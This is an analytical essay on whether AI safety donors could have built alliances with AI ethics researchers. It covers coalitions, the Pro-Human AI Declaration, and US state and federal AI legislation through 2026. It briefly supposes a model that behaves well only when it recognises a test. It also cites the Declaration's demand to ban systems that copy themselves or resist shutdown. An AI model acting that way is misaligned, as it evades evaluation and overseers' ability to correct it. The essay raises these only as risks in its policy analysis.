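That month, according to Fortune (2025), Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on societal issues such as bias and disinformation. This fits Leicht's account, since the government evidently considered work on present harms expendable. But the institute survived, which suggests a government can end a safety body's work on bias without abolishing the body.

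American officials haven't always dropped bias as a subject of AI work. ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium* (2026) describes a group of outside organisations that work on AI measurement with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. More than a year into Trump's term, the consortium's subjects included bias in generative AI as well as chemical and biological security.

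### A movement that changes its mind

Allies might also change what a movement wants. Leicht wrote in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025) that arguments about loss of control are too complicated to attract a mass following. A popular movement would have to draw on existing worries about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies. It would also need simple demands that rarely change to hold its members together, but useful safety demands change often. A movement built in 2023 around a pause at GPT-4's level of ability would have been stuck with an unworkable demand two years later.

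Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can tell from the number of deaths whether they are succeeding. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. A leader who wants to change course therefore has little evidence to show the members, and more popular causes, including bias and discrimination, can take over.

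Leicht's latest statement of the problem, *Seductive Salience* (April 2026), concerns the laws such a movement would produce. He observes that many mainstream critics of AI also doubt that it is powerful. People who think AI is a scam and people who think it is dangerous can unite to block a bill, as they did with the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, but they divide when somebody has to write one. Leicht thinks a clumsy law could be worse for frontier safety than no law. Heavy restrictions on release, for instance, might lead companies to use their strongest models only internally, where the public has less influence over them.

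Most of this concerns public campaigns. A grant to a statistician who measures bias in language models doesn't bring people to protests or give the statistician a vote on the safety movement's demands.

Even quiet grants can be noticed, however. Leicht writes that senior Trump administration officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the major donors. A grant to a policy group such as the AI Now Institute might have led officials to dismiss the group as a front for safety donors and the donors' other grantees as part of the left. A university grant for better test methods would have carried much less political risk but done much less to build an alliance. A donor who kept the grants quiet enough to avoid political damage would have had to justify them mainly by the research they produced.

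Leicht's own position allows something close to joint funding. He favours narrow organisations that represent a particular group, and praises Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. He suggests that other organisations could work on labour or artists' copyright. A safety donor who supported a dozen such groups would pay for work on present harms, though more for advocacy than for research.

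Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) suggests that having too few allies is also dangerous. It discusses a violent attack that safety insiders condemned and some other opponents of AI celebrated. It argues that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of a technical community raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. A single attack can't establish that, but any assessment of the drawbacks of alliances should also include the risks of not having them.

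### The asteroid and the zoning laws

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that safety advocates who comment on housing or the Middle East lose credibility with everyone who disagrees with them. It compares them to an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies to Congress and founds an institute to deflect it, but she also posts constantly about zoning reform, and people begin to wonder whether she really believes in the asteroid. The essay concludes that safety advocates should take part in the politics that their aim requires, such as licensing and treaties, and avoid all other politics.

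The essay's main evidence is climate change, which became partisan even though campaigners had a message that should have appealed to everyone. Industries that stood to lose from carbon taxes spent decades and billions of dollars presenting the cause as left-wing. The left also already liked the proposed solutions, such as regulation and international coordination. Then activists took up many other causes, which convinced persuadable Republicans that climate policy was part of a package they didn't want. To avoid this, the essay recommends that AI safety organisations take no position on unrelated matters, that people in public roles keep their other causes to themselves, and that the movement recruit champions in both parties.

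The industry campaign and the left's preference for regulation would have existed even if every climate activist had talked only about climate. The essay offers no way to tell how much activists added by speaking about other causes. AI companies could fund a similar campaign whatever safety advocates said about housing.

One commenter called the climate story too simple, because almost half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favoured climate action. This commenter expected AI safety to divide nationalists from internationalists instead. Another tested the argument on two activists, saying that Greta Thunberg's turn to other issues seemed to have weakened her climate message, but that the software campaigner Richard Stallman posts about many subjects and nobody could doubt that he cares about the climate.

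A commenter sympathetic to the left thought the safety community had missed one of its biggest chances by keeping away from the left, because people who shared the left's suspicion of profit would have been less willing to join the companies building AI. Others replied that much of the left considers AI a scam, and that some prominent Republicans, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, are seriously worried about AI.

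None of the essay's examples of a second cause involves AI, so it offers little direct evidence about ethics grants. An astronomer who also studied the small meteorites that damage houses would not arouse suspicion, and might even seem more credible. Bias audits are closer to that case than to the essay's zoning laws example. They would become a political burden if voters saw research on discrimination as part of a set of left-wing causes, and it would take survey evidence to find out whether voters do.

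### What allies would rather not hear

An alliance might also discourage safety researchers from saying things that their allies in AI ethics would think weird. A commenter on *We are fighting a shared battle*, Futerman's essay calling for an alliance, worried that members of large coalitions find it harder to reason well and openly.

For example, a safety researcher might have evidence that a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. The researcher leaves this out of a joint briefing because it would embarrass an ally who regards language models as overhyped text predictors. In return, the ally drops a criticism of a company that employs the researcher's friends. The briefing then omits the two things most worth knowing for the legislator who reads it.

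Silence about how capable AI is likely to become would be the most damaging. Futerman (2023) thinks people can leave that question open and still oppose AI companies together. David Mathers replied that the answer affects how much harm to expect, and therefore whether opposing AI development is worth the downsides. He said that wind farms harm wildlife, but that this doesn't make them bad overall. Futerman answered that even unintelligent systems could cause a catastrophe if someone connected them to nuclear weapons, and that he was writing for people who already considered the risks too high.

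Mathers made the stronger argument in this exchange. He pointed out that a danger from nuclear command systems calls for a rule about those systems, while a danger from superintelligence calls for limits on very capable AI, whatever its purpose. Allies who agree not to discuss capability will find it hard to choose between these two policies.

Another commenter defended the idea of an alliance, arguing that a cost to reasoning doesn't show that a coalition makes its members think worse overall, because allies also bring knowledge that the others lack. This is correct, but that benefit doesn't show that they think better overall. The balance probably depends on what the allies do together. Two groups that publish separately and meet to compare results can learn from each other with little pressure to keep quiet, but the pressure is much greater when they have to sign the same letter.

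A researcher who hopes to have a grant renewed may avoid conclusions that the donor would dislike. Ethics researchers have been some of the sharpest critics of the belief that AI could cause human extinction, and a few years of funding from people who hold that belief might have softened their criticism. Safety researchers would then have had fewer people pointing out their mistakes.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) argues that allies can be useful without sharing one's beliefs. It cites more than 800 community groups in 49 US states that were organising against data centres, which they expected to drain local water, raise electricity bills and enrich distant shareholders. Community opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. A resident who helps block a data centre may slow AI development without having any opinion on superintelligence.

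### Help that was coming anyway

The data-centre protests also suggest that joint funding may have been unnecessary. People worried about their own water and electricity bills without a grant from an AI safety donor. Alliances between people who distrust each other don't always need a common funder. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, promises to work with people who have other concerns. Its example is the West, which cooperated with the East on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on nonproliferation treaties while still threatened by it. But both governments already feared nuclear war, while some ethics researchers don't believe there is a danger of extinction.

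Politicians may also reach the same position without much help from advocates. By 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had taken up AI safety. Leicht thinks their wing of the Democratic Party would have turned against AI anyway, because the subject fit so well with its case against unrestrained corporations. He credits safety advocates with a real contribution, though its size is hard to estimate. The effect of a research grant made ten years earlier would be even harder to estimate than the effect of talking to politicians directly.

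Ethics research also had other funders, and a new donor's grants can replace theirs. Suppose Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 in 2019 to an auditing team that another foundation was about to support. That foundation could have spent its $500,000 on the next project on its list, perhaps one on housing or voting rights. The audit would have gone ahead either way, so the actual effect of Open Philanthropy's grant would have been to fund the other project.

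This argument holds only if another donor would have funded the work. The largest pledges for work on present harms came in 2023 and later, and a team looking for money in 2017 had fewer funders to ask. Existing foundations also had little reason to pay for some of the work that would have mattered most to a safety donor. A civil rights foundation might well fund an audit of hiring software, but it would be much less likely to pay the same auditors to spend a year working out how to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

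## Whether grants could have created an alliance

Even if a safety donor had been willing to fund those auditors, they would have had to accept the money, and it would then have had to make them allies as well as grantees.

### Would they have taken the money?

Some of the best-known ethics researchers object to money tied to effective altruism, as well as to being left out. In *Wired* in November 2022, Timnit Gebru argued that rich donors close to the movement were funding the race to build the systems they warned about and calling it safety. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, traces the donors' ideas about superintelligence to twentieth-century eugenics. The complaint about industry ties had some basis, since Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million and Dustin Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. A grant can end a researcher's exclusion,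 but it can't do much to resolve her objection if she thinks the donor's philosophy descends from eugenics, and she may take the offer as an attempt to buy her silence.

An offer in 2016 would probably have met fewer refusals. Ethics groups were then used to taking money from donors they criticised. Google sponsored several of them until 2021, when the field's main conference suspended its sponsorship and Black in AI, Queer in AI and Widening NLP stopped taking its money. They had tolerated Google until it pushed out Gebru and dismissed her colleague Margaret Mitchell, both of whom they knew. Effective altruism's worst moments also came after 2016. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's biggest donors, collapsed in November 2022, and the pause letter followed four months later.

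A grant programme that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran in 2015 offers a small precedent. Its money came from Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, which gave about $1.2 million. One recipient was Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigned against autonomous weapons. Two years later the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, with which Asaro worked, showed FLI's film *Slaughterbots* to diplomats in Geneva. Cooperation therefore followed the grant, but both sides already opposed the weapons and might have worked together anyway.

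Some of the hostility, however, predated 2023. Kate Crawford, who would soon co-found the AI Now Institute, complained in the *New York Times* in June 2016 that affluent white men were worrying about superintelligence while software was already discriminating against other people. A donor in 2016 could have found plenty of statisticians and lawyers willing to accept grants, but perhaps not the people whose opinion of the pause letter would carry most weight in 2023. By the time Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute in December 2021, Ford, MacArthur and other foundations were ready to fund it.

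### The meeting in New Orleans

An alliance roughly like the one supporters of joint funding imagine did eventually form. In January 2026, about ninety people met at a Marriott in New Orleans at the invitation of Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of FLI. None of the guests knew who else was coming until they walked into the room, according to *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026).

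The biographies in Future of Life Institute's *Keep The Future Human* (2026) show that participants came from AI safety, AI ethics and both sides of politics. The safety participants included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, three people from the Center for AI Safety and the head of PauseAI US. The ethics participants included the director of the AI and human rights programme at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the American Civil Liberties Union's head of analytics and the research director of Black in AI Safety and Ethics. Two people came from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Colin McGlynn came from Demand Progress, a progressive group that believes the tension between "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety" is counterproductive for both sides.

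The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March. It started with the support of more than 40 organisations, according to NBC News's *Pro-human AI declaration brings together unlikely group calling for trustworthy tech*, and has since gathered 313. Its 33 principles include a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories also make demands that any safety organisation could have written: off-switches for powerful systems, independent review before anyone develops highly autonomous ones, and a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist being shut down.

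Other principles are much closer to AI ethics. Under these, people should have power over their personal data, including data already used in training. When an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to find out why and who is responsible. Developers and deployers should both be liable for defects. But none of the 33 principles mentions bias or discrimination, the subject the ethics field is best known for, presumably because Heritage and Steve Bannon's *War Room* were involved. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, supported the spirit of the principles and attached its own statement, which does raise discriminatory outcomes and workers' civil rights.

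Nguyen reports that even the least popular position won the approval of 94% of the people at the meeting. This level of agreement is less surprising given that FLI had chosen the guests and its partners had worked on the text in earlier workshops, so awkward questions could have been dropped by January.

### Who paid, and for what

FLI hosted the meeting and managed the drafting. It also launched a related advertising campaign with an announced budget of up to $8 million (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). Much of FLI's wealth comes from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, so a donor worried about catastrophe helped bring the two fields together. The money paid for hotel rooms, facilitators, polling and advertisements, and nobody first had to fund ethics research such as an audit of hiring software.

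The second alliance, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is more institutional. Project Liberty's *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026) announced it on 15 September. Project Liberty is the billionaire Frank McCourt's organisation, which campaigns for people to control their own data. The coalition names five co-founders, including McCourt and FLI's Anthony Aguirre. Its steering committee consists of Project Liberty, FLI, the Montreal research institute Mila, Ergo Impact, and Omidyar Network, which has long funded work on technology and democracy. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest safety donor, isn't on the committee.

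The Coalition's aims are vaguer than the Declaration's. It wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and has set up groups to coordinate policy, design an alternative set of AI systems, work with countries other than the United States and China, test campaign messages and create demand for better products. Members can agree to all of this without taking any view on superintelligence. This makes the Coalition easy to join, so membership is weak evidence that ethics groups have come to share the donors' main worry.

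### Who stayed away

Three of the most prominent ethics organisations, the AI Now Institute, the Distributed AI Research Institute and Data & Society, sent nobody to New Orleans. AI Now and the American Civil Liberties Union aren't members of the Coalition. The Coalition does include the Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose founder, Marc Rotenberg, has worked on AI and human rights for years and was in New Orleans.

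The absent groups had plenty of allies. In July 2025 more than 90 labour, civil rights, environmental and consumer organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan against the Trump administration's AI policy, which they called a giveaway to Big Tech, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Consumer groups launch 'People's AI Action Plan' to counter free-for-all development*. The AI Now Institute's list of supporters includes Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute. It also includes four organisations that had people in New Orleans six months after the launch: EPIC, the campaign group Ekō, Economic Security California and Demand Progress's education fund. The two networks therefore overlap, with a handful of groups already active in both.

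These networks also offer a rough test of whether a shared funder creates allies. Omidyar Network (2025) co-chairs Humanity AI, the foundations' joint initiative, and sits on the Coalition's steering committee. AI Now has a Humanity AI grant, and Data & Society received $500,000 from the MacArthur Foundation in support of the initiative. AI Now hasn't joined the Coalition, though it would be an obvious recruit if a common donor were enough. The test is weak because the grants are recent and small, and Omidyar Network may never have suggested that AI Now join.

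Meredith Whittaker's signature on the Declaration is more surprising than any of these absences. Whittaker, who founded AI Now with Crawford and now runs the Signal Foundation, was scathing in 2023 about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings of an existential threat. Yet the Declaration she signed in 2026 would prohibit superintelligence. She may have signed because of the clauses on corporate power and accepted the rest. Alliances usually work this way, and signing did not require her to change her opinion of effective altruism.

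### From bail algorithms to frontier models

Encode is the clearest case of an organisation that moved from one field to the other. Sneha Revanur, then a 15-year-old in San Jose, started it as Encode Justice in 2020. California was about to vote on Proposition 25, which would have replaced cash bail with algorithms that estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. Revanur had read about racial bias in such software and organised other students against the measure. Voters rejected it that November, but the bail industry had spent heavily to defeat it, and the students probably contributed little to the result.

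The group then campaigned on facial recognition and surveillance in schools, both common subjects in AI ethics. After ChatGPT came out, it also began campaigning on frontier models. In 2024 it was one of three sponsors of California's SB 1047, along with the political arms of the Center for AI Safety and Economic Security California. It later hired Nathan Calvin, who had worked on the bill on the Center for AI Safety's side, and dropped "Justice" from its name.

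Encode began with student volunteers and no large donor. In 2023 it received a grant from the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, which Omidyar Network and other foundations had set up for young people's technology groups. These funders focused on present harms, but Encode still became one of the main lobbyists for frontier safety laws. Working on a bill with safety organisations, and then hiring from them, seems to have mattered more than who had paid for its earlier campaigns. Showing otherwise would require evidence that safety donors' grants came before Encode's interest in frontier models and that similar youth groups without such grants kept to their old subjects.

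Encode's funding has still caused it trouble. In 2025, after Encode opposed OpenAI's plan to restructure as a more conventional company, OpenAI subpoenaed it for information about its links to Elon Musk. Calvin said that Musk had not funded Encode. A company that looks for a hidden donor behind a critic will presumably look harder when there is one. This drawback of joint funding would appear only after the alliance began to antagonize someone.

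### A fund that got its way

The best-documented case of donors trying to shape a movement supports some of the ethics researchers' fears. In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis studied the Garland Fund, which the young heir Charles Garland set up in 1922 with about a million dollars for radical causes. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) was then most concerned with lynching and mob violence, while the fund's directors cared more about labour and education. Drawing on letters and internal records, Francis argues that the directors used the NAACP's need for money to move it towards a legal campaign against segregated schools, which eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*. She calls this "movement capture".

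Other factors could explain at least part of the shift. A Senate filibuster had killed the NAACP's anti-lynching bill in 1922, which gave the NAACP a good reason to try the courts. It still lobbied for new anti-lynching bills through the 1930s. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP for most of the 1920s, sat on the fund's board, so the NAACP may also have influenced the fund. The fund pledged $100,000 for the legal campaign in 1930, but it never paid the full amount because the Depression ruined its investments.

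If Francis is right, joint funding in 2017 could have worked quite well for the donors, because small ethics groups with few other backers might have drifted from studying bail software towards testing dangerous models. But that drift would have made the groups less useful as allies, since an auditor who vouches for safety researchers persuades other auditors only if they believe she reached that view on her own. The Garland Fund's grant also went to an organisation with members, branches and a cause of its own, which was much better able to resist a donor than a research team of five would be.

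### A campaign that bought the wrong alliance

Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013) describes how foundation money failed to produce a climate law. In the late 2000s, American foundations put very large sums into climate policy, and leading environmental groups joined with corporations such as General Electric and Duke Energy to promote a cap-and-trade bill, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. The House passed the bill by seven votes in June 2009, but the Senate gave up on it in July 2010 without voting.

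Skocpol, a sociologist and political scientist, blames the bill's failure on a strategy of insider bargaining. The environmental groups had negotiated with companies and moderate senators, and had little organisation in the states when Republican voters and activists turned against the bill. She contrasts this with health care reform, which passed in March 2010. A coalition called Health Care for America Now had unions and community groups working for that reform in most states, and its foundation money included more than $25 million from Atlantic Philanthropies. Both campaigns were well funded, and in her account the important difference was which groups the money brought in.

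Two campaigns are limited evidence, and they differed in other ways. Democrats had wanted health reform for decades, while several of their senators came from coal-mining states, and a recession is a bad time to propose higher energy prices. Even the successful coalition failed to get the public insurance plan it wanted most. Still, Skocpol's distinction helps in judging what ethics grants could have done. The grants would have connected professors, auditors and think-tank staff, the same sort of people who staffed the cap-and-trade campaign. In 2026, by contrast, FLI deliberately kept companies out because its staff had noticed that companies came to dominate any meeting they attended, and it brought in the American Federation of Teachers, which has about 1.8 million members.

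### Money, a common enemy or a worried public

A shared funder, a shared opponent, or growing public worry about AI might explain why these alliances formed in 2025 and 2026.

FLI's history makes the first explanation hard to accept on its own. The same organisation held a conference at Asilomar in 2017 whose principles Sam Altman and Musk endorsed. In 2023, when it was already rich, it published the letter that infuriated ethics researchers, and in 2026 it brought some of their colleagues to New Orleans. Its approach did change, since it spent months consulting people before it published anything, and the same patience might have worked three years earlier. But Aguirre gave Nguyen another reason, which was that the US government, once the only body able to restrain the companies, was now backing them.

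The teachers' union signed a declaration calling for criminal penalties for some AI executives, even though it had accepted $23 million from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 to train teachers to use AI. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Nguyen that the union and FLI had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it". She thought the union could push lawmakers only so far on child safety by itself, but that lawmakers would get nervous if other unions, churches and some conservatives joined in. These groups needed someone to introduce them to each other, which FLI did.

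Public worry made the introductions easier. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a bipartisan surge of discontent with AI companies that gave safety advocates a new opportunity, although research by the Seismic Foundation found that people rank existential risk below lost jobs and damage to relationships. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters, found large majorities for human oversight. But the poll came a few weeks after the New Orleans meeting and asked people to choose between pairs of statements in which the institute had an interest, so it can't show that public concern had grown or that growing concern had brought anyone to the meeting.

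It is possible to get better evidence. If money was the cause, organisations that received grants from FLI or Omidyar Network should have signed sooner than similar organisations that applied and were turned down, and they should lose interest when the grants end. If a shared opponent was the cause, membership should jump after the companies win something in Washington, and some members should leave when a company settles with one of the partners. One such settlement has already happened, between Microsoft and the teachers' unions, on protecting students' data. Weingarten was still in the alliance in September 2026, when Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that she was praising the agreement while preparing to speak at FLI's next event, beside Bannon and Bernie Sanders. If public worry was enough, similar alliances should appear in countries where people are equally anxious and no donor has paid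 for a meeting.

On present evidence, a common opponent and, to a lesser extent, a modest amount of organising money were enough to create the alliance. This counts against the idea that an alliance needed a decade of research grants, but less against the idea that early grants would have made it wider. Many of the groups that came to New Orleans had never quarrelled with the safety field, and Weingarten's union had barely heard of it. Most of the prominent research institutes that had quarrelled with it stayed away. A donor might have got to know those institutes in 2016, when there was still a fair chance they would welcome an offer.

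## Whether broader alliances win laws that reduce catastrophic risk

Winning those institutes over would have reduced catastrophic risk only if their support changed what governments did. By December 2026, enough AI bills had passed or been defeated to give a rough idea of how effective broad alliances are. The results partly support Leicht's view that such alliances can block a law more easily than they can write one, though the best-known blocking vote was closer than it looked.

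### The vote against the moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This was a form of preemption, in which a national law overrides state or local laws on the same subject. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove the provision.

The opposition was very broad. It included the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals, according to CalMatters. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) describes a letter from most Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, and another from parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation, helped organise more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state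 legislators, according to *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill* (MacKenzie). Encode, which had moved from working on bail algorithms to frontier models, signed a joint letter with Common Sense Media and other child-safety groups.

But the moratorium nearly survived. The weekend before the vote, Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed it, reached a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. The ban would have lasted five years, and states could still have protected children online and stopped AI from copying performers' voices. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that Blackburn dropped the deal in less than 24 hours. She then sponsored the amendment that removed the provision.

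Cruz said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He had an obvious reason to say so, but the arithmetic supports him. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. An amendment fails on a tie, so even with all 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favour, removing the moratorium took four Republicans. Andrews counts four Republican senators who had opposed it loudly from the start, including Blackburn. If the other three had held firm and nobody had joined them, the vote would have been 50–50 and the moratorium would have stayed in. Once Blackburn switched, other Republicans had little reason to vote for a moratorium that was going to be removed anyway, and even Cruz voted to remove it. The 99 votes are therefore weak evidence of how many senators the campaign had persuaded.

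The AI provision also faced opposition in the House, where Marjorie Taylor Greene and others threatened to vote against the final bill if the provision stayed in. The House passed that bill 218 to 214, so two Republicans who carried out the threat could have defeated it. But legislators often make such threats and then vote with their party, and Trump badly wanted the bill.

Blackburn's speech on the Senate floor was about children online, deepfakes and the voices and likenesses of entertainers. Her focus on these present harms supports the argument that legislators act on damage they can see. But the people who had made this damage visible were mostly bereaved parents and Nashville musicians. AI ethics researchers had documented some of the same problems, but it is hard to argue that Blackburn would have kept the deal if they had published less. Cruz also tried to use the breadth of the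 opposition against it. He blamed China, Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups that he accused of wanting "woke AI". He left out the Republican governors, whose opposition made his attack easy to ignore in this case.

The vote left states free to impose duties on developers, though it imposed none itself. California adopted its frontier law less than three months later. Critics of the Cruz–Blackburn text feared it would stop states from enforcing any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Developers would have argued that a law on catastrophic risk imposed such a burden.

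The alliance had to fight again in November 2025, when Trump asked Congress to put a similar ban in the annual defence bill. Dozens of state attorneys general objected (Insurance Journal, *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, 2025), and Congress left the ban out. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order telling the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The alliance has much less power over the Justice Department than over Congress.

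### Why California signed the second bill

Blocking the moratorium mattered for catastrophic risk mainly because it protected state laws on frontier AI. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first serious attempt at such a law, California's SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. The state attorney general could have sued developers that did not comply.

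SB 1047 had a fairly broad alliance behind it. Encode and its two co-sponsors had the support of the actors' union, the National Organization for Women, Elon Musk and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. OpenAI, Google, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. Eight other California Democrats in Congress asked Governor Newsom to veto it.

Wiener had made large concessions by then. He gave up a proposed state agency for frontier models and agreed that the attorney general could generally sue for damages only if harm had occurred or was imminent. Both houses passed the bill by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. AI ethics researchers usually think about risk in a similar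 way. This may not have been his real reason, since the industry had lobbied him hard. In the same month he signed seventeen other AI bills, including several on deepfakes and one requiring developers to disclose information about their training data.

In 2024, California enacted laws on AI's present harms, but the governor vetoed its bill on catastrophic risk. Supporters of an alliance could argue that this happened because each group brought its own bill, and that a package covering both concerns would have been harder to veto. Nobody tried one, and it would also have drawn opposition from everyone who opposed any part of it.

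After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. The group favoured transparency, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of its advice. SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to publish a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. They may not punish certain employees who warn of serious danger. The bill left out SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care, shutdown requirement and annual audit. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

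SB 1047 and SB 53 make an unusually good comparison because they had the same author and went to the same governor. Encode and Economic Security California's political arm sponsored both bills. The Center for AI Safety's political arm also sponsored the first, and the Secure AI Project, another safety group, replaced it on the second, so the alliance was no broader. But SB 53 put a lighter burden on companies, and Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about the amended SB 1047, endorsed it. The fight over the moratorium had also given Democratic governors a reason to show that states could regulate AI sensibly. Nothing here suggests that the first bill needed more allies on the left.

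New York's RAISE Act lost its strictest parts even later, after the legislature had passed it. The version passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hinton and Bengio supported this bill as well, and tech industry groups fought it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to replace most of the text with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on releasing such models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's fifteen days, and gained a new office in its Department of Financial Services.

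Both laws bind frontier developers, but only loosely. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Musk's company xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare and general account of how it manages risk. California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York's office has some power to write detailed rules, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise software companies across the country very rigorously.

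Progressive allies should have been most useful in these two states, where Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office. They may well have helped the bills pass the legislatures, but they couldn't preserve the provisions that would have let a state act before a disaster. If a donor had spent ten years building support on the left, the bills would still have gone to the same governors, who were listening to the same companies.

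### Audits in return for state laws

In June 2026 a bipartisan draft bill in Congress gave the allies a reason to split. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, wanted to preempt state AI laws, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wanted oversight of frontier developers. Their Great American AI Act combined the two. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the 269-page draft would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day, and would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

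The draft contained much that AI safety groups had wanted for years. It would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, $100 million a year and the power to license outside auditors. Illinois legislators had passed an audit requirement in May, but it left developers to choose and pay their auditors under vague standards. Bullock expects auditors in such a market to compete to give customers the least trouble. Under the draft, CAISI could have written rules on conflicts of interest and revoked the licences of auditors that broke them.

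Consumer and civil rights groups would have suffered much of the harm. The sponsors said that states could still regulate how companies use AI, but Bullock argues that courts would probably look at what a state law does in practice, whatever its stated purpose. He cites a case in which the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from animals that slaughterhouses had handled in a prohibited way, because the ban worked as an order to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same reasoning, a rule about what a chatbot may say to a child could count as a rule about training, if training is the only practical way to comply. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have overridden a Texas ban on building AI to produce child sexual abuse material, California's training-data law and Colorado's rules on automated decisions.

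The safety groups mostly did not take the audits and abandon the other groups, though this was the time to do so if they cared only about catastrophic risk. ARI ran advertisements in Trahan's state against a ban on state AI laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed its preemption. On 18 June the Alliance and more than a hundred other organisations signed a letter, Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026). The other signatories included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, and the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, neither of which had sent anyone to New Orleans five months earlier.

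The letter called the draft's proposals on audits and enforcement legitimate, but said that Congress could pass them without preemption. It used an example from the safety field to explain why all state laws were at risk: the only way to comply with a rule against helping users build a bioweapon is to change how the model is trained. A common threat seems to have been enough to get ethics institutes and a safety group to sign the same text, whatever they thought of each other's donors.

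Safety groups also had reasons of their own to refuse. Bullock, who describes himself as "an AI safety guy", called the draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good. It would have frozen state law until 2029, just as the risks were growing. He also thought it made no political sense for a bill with nothing on child safety to override child-safety laws, which have powerful supporters.

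The main disagreement was over whether to repair the draft. Bullock wanted to improve the bill and narrow its preemption. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the "Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026"* urged Congress not to amend it, and to take up bills on privacy, scams, chatbot liability, surveillance pricing and data centres instead. Some of these bills could help many people, but none addresses how developers test frontier models. An alliance that followed this advice would have stayed united but given up the audits.

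The sponsors revised the June draft and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would stop states from adding duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, but leave them mostly free to legislate on other matters. The June draft would have given safety groups audits partly by overriding state laws that other groups supported. Under the new bill, safety groups would give up the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws for a stronger federal version, and states would keep control of child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

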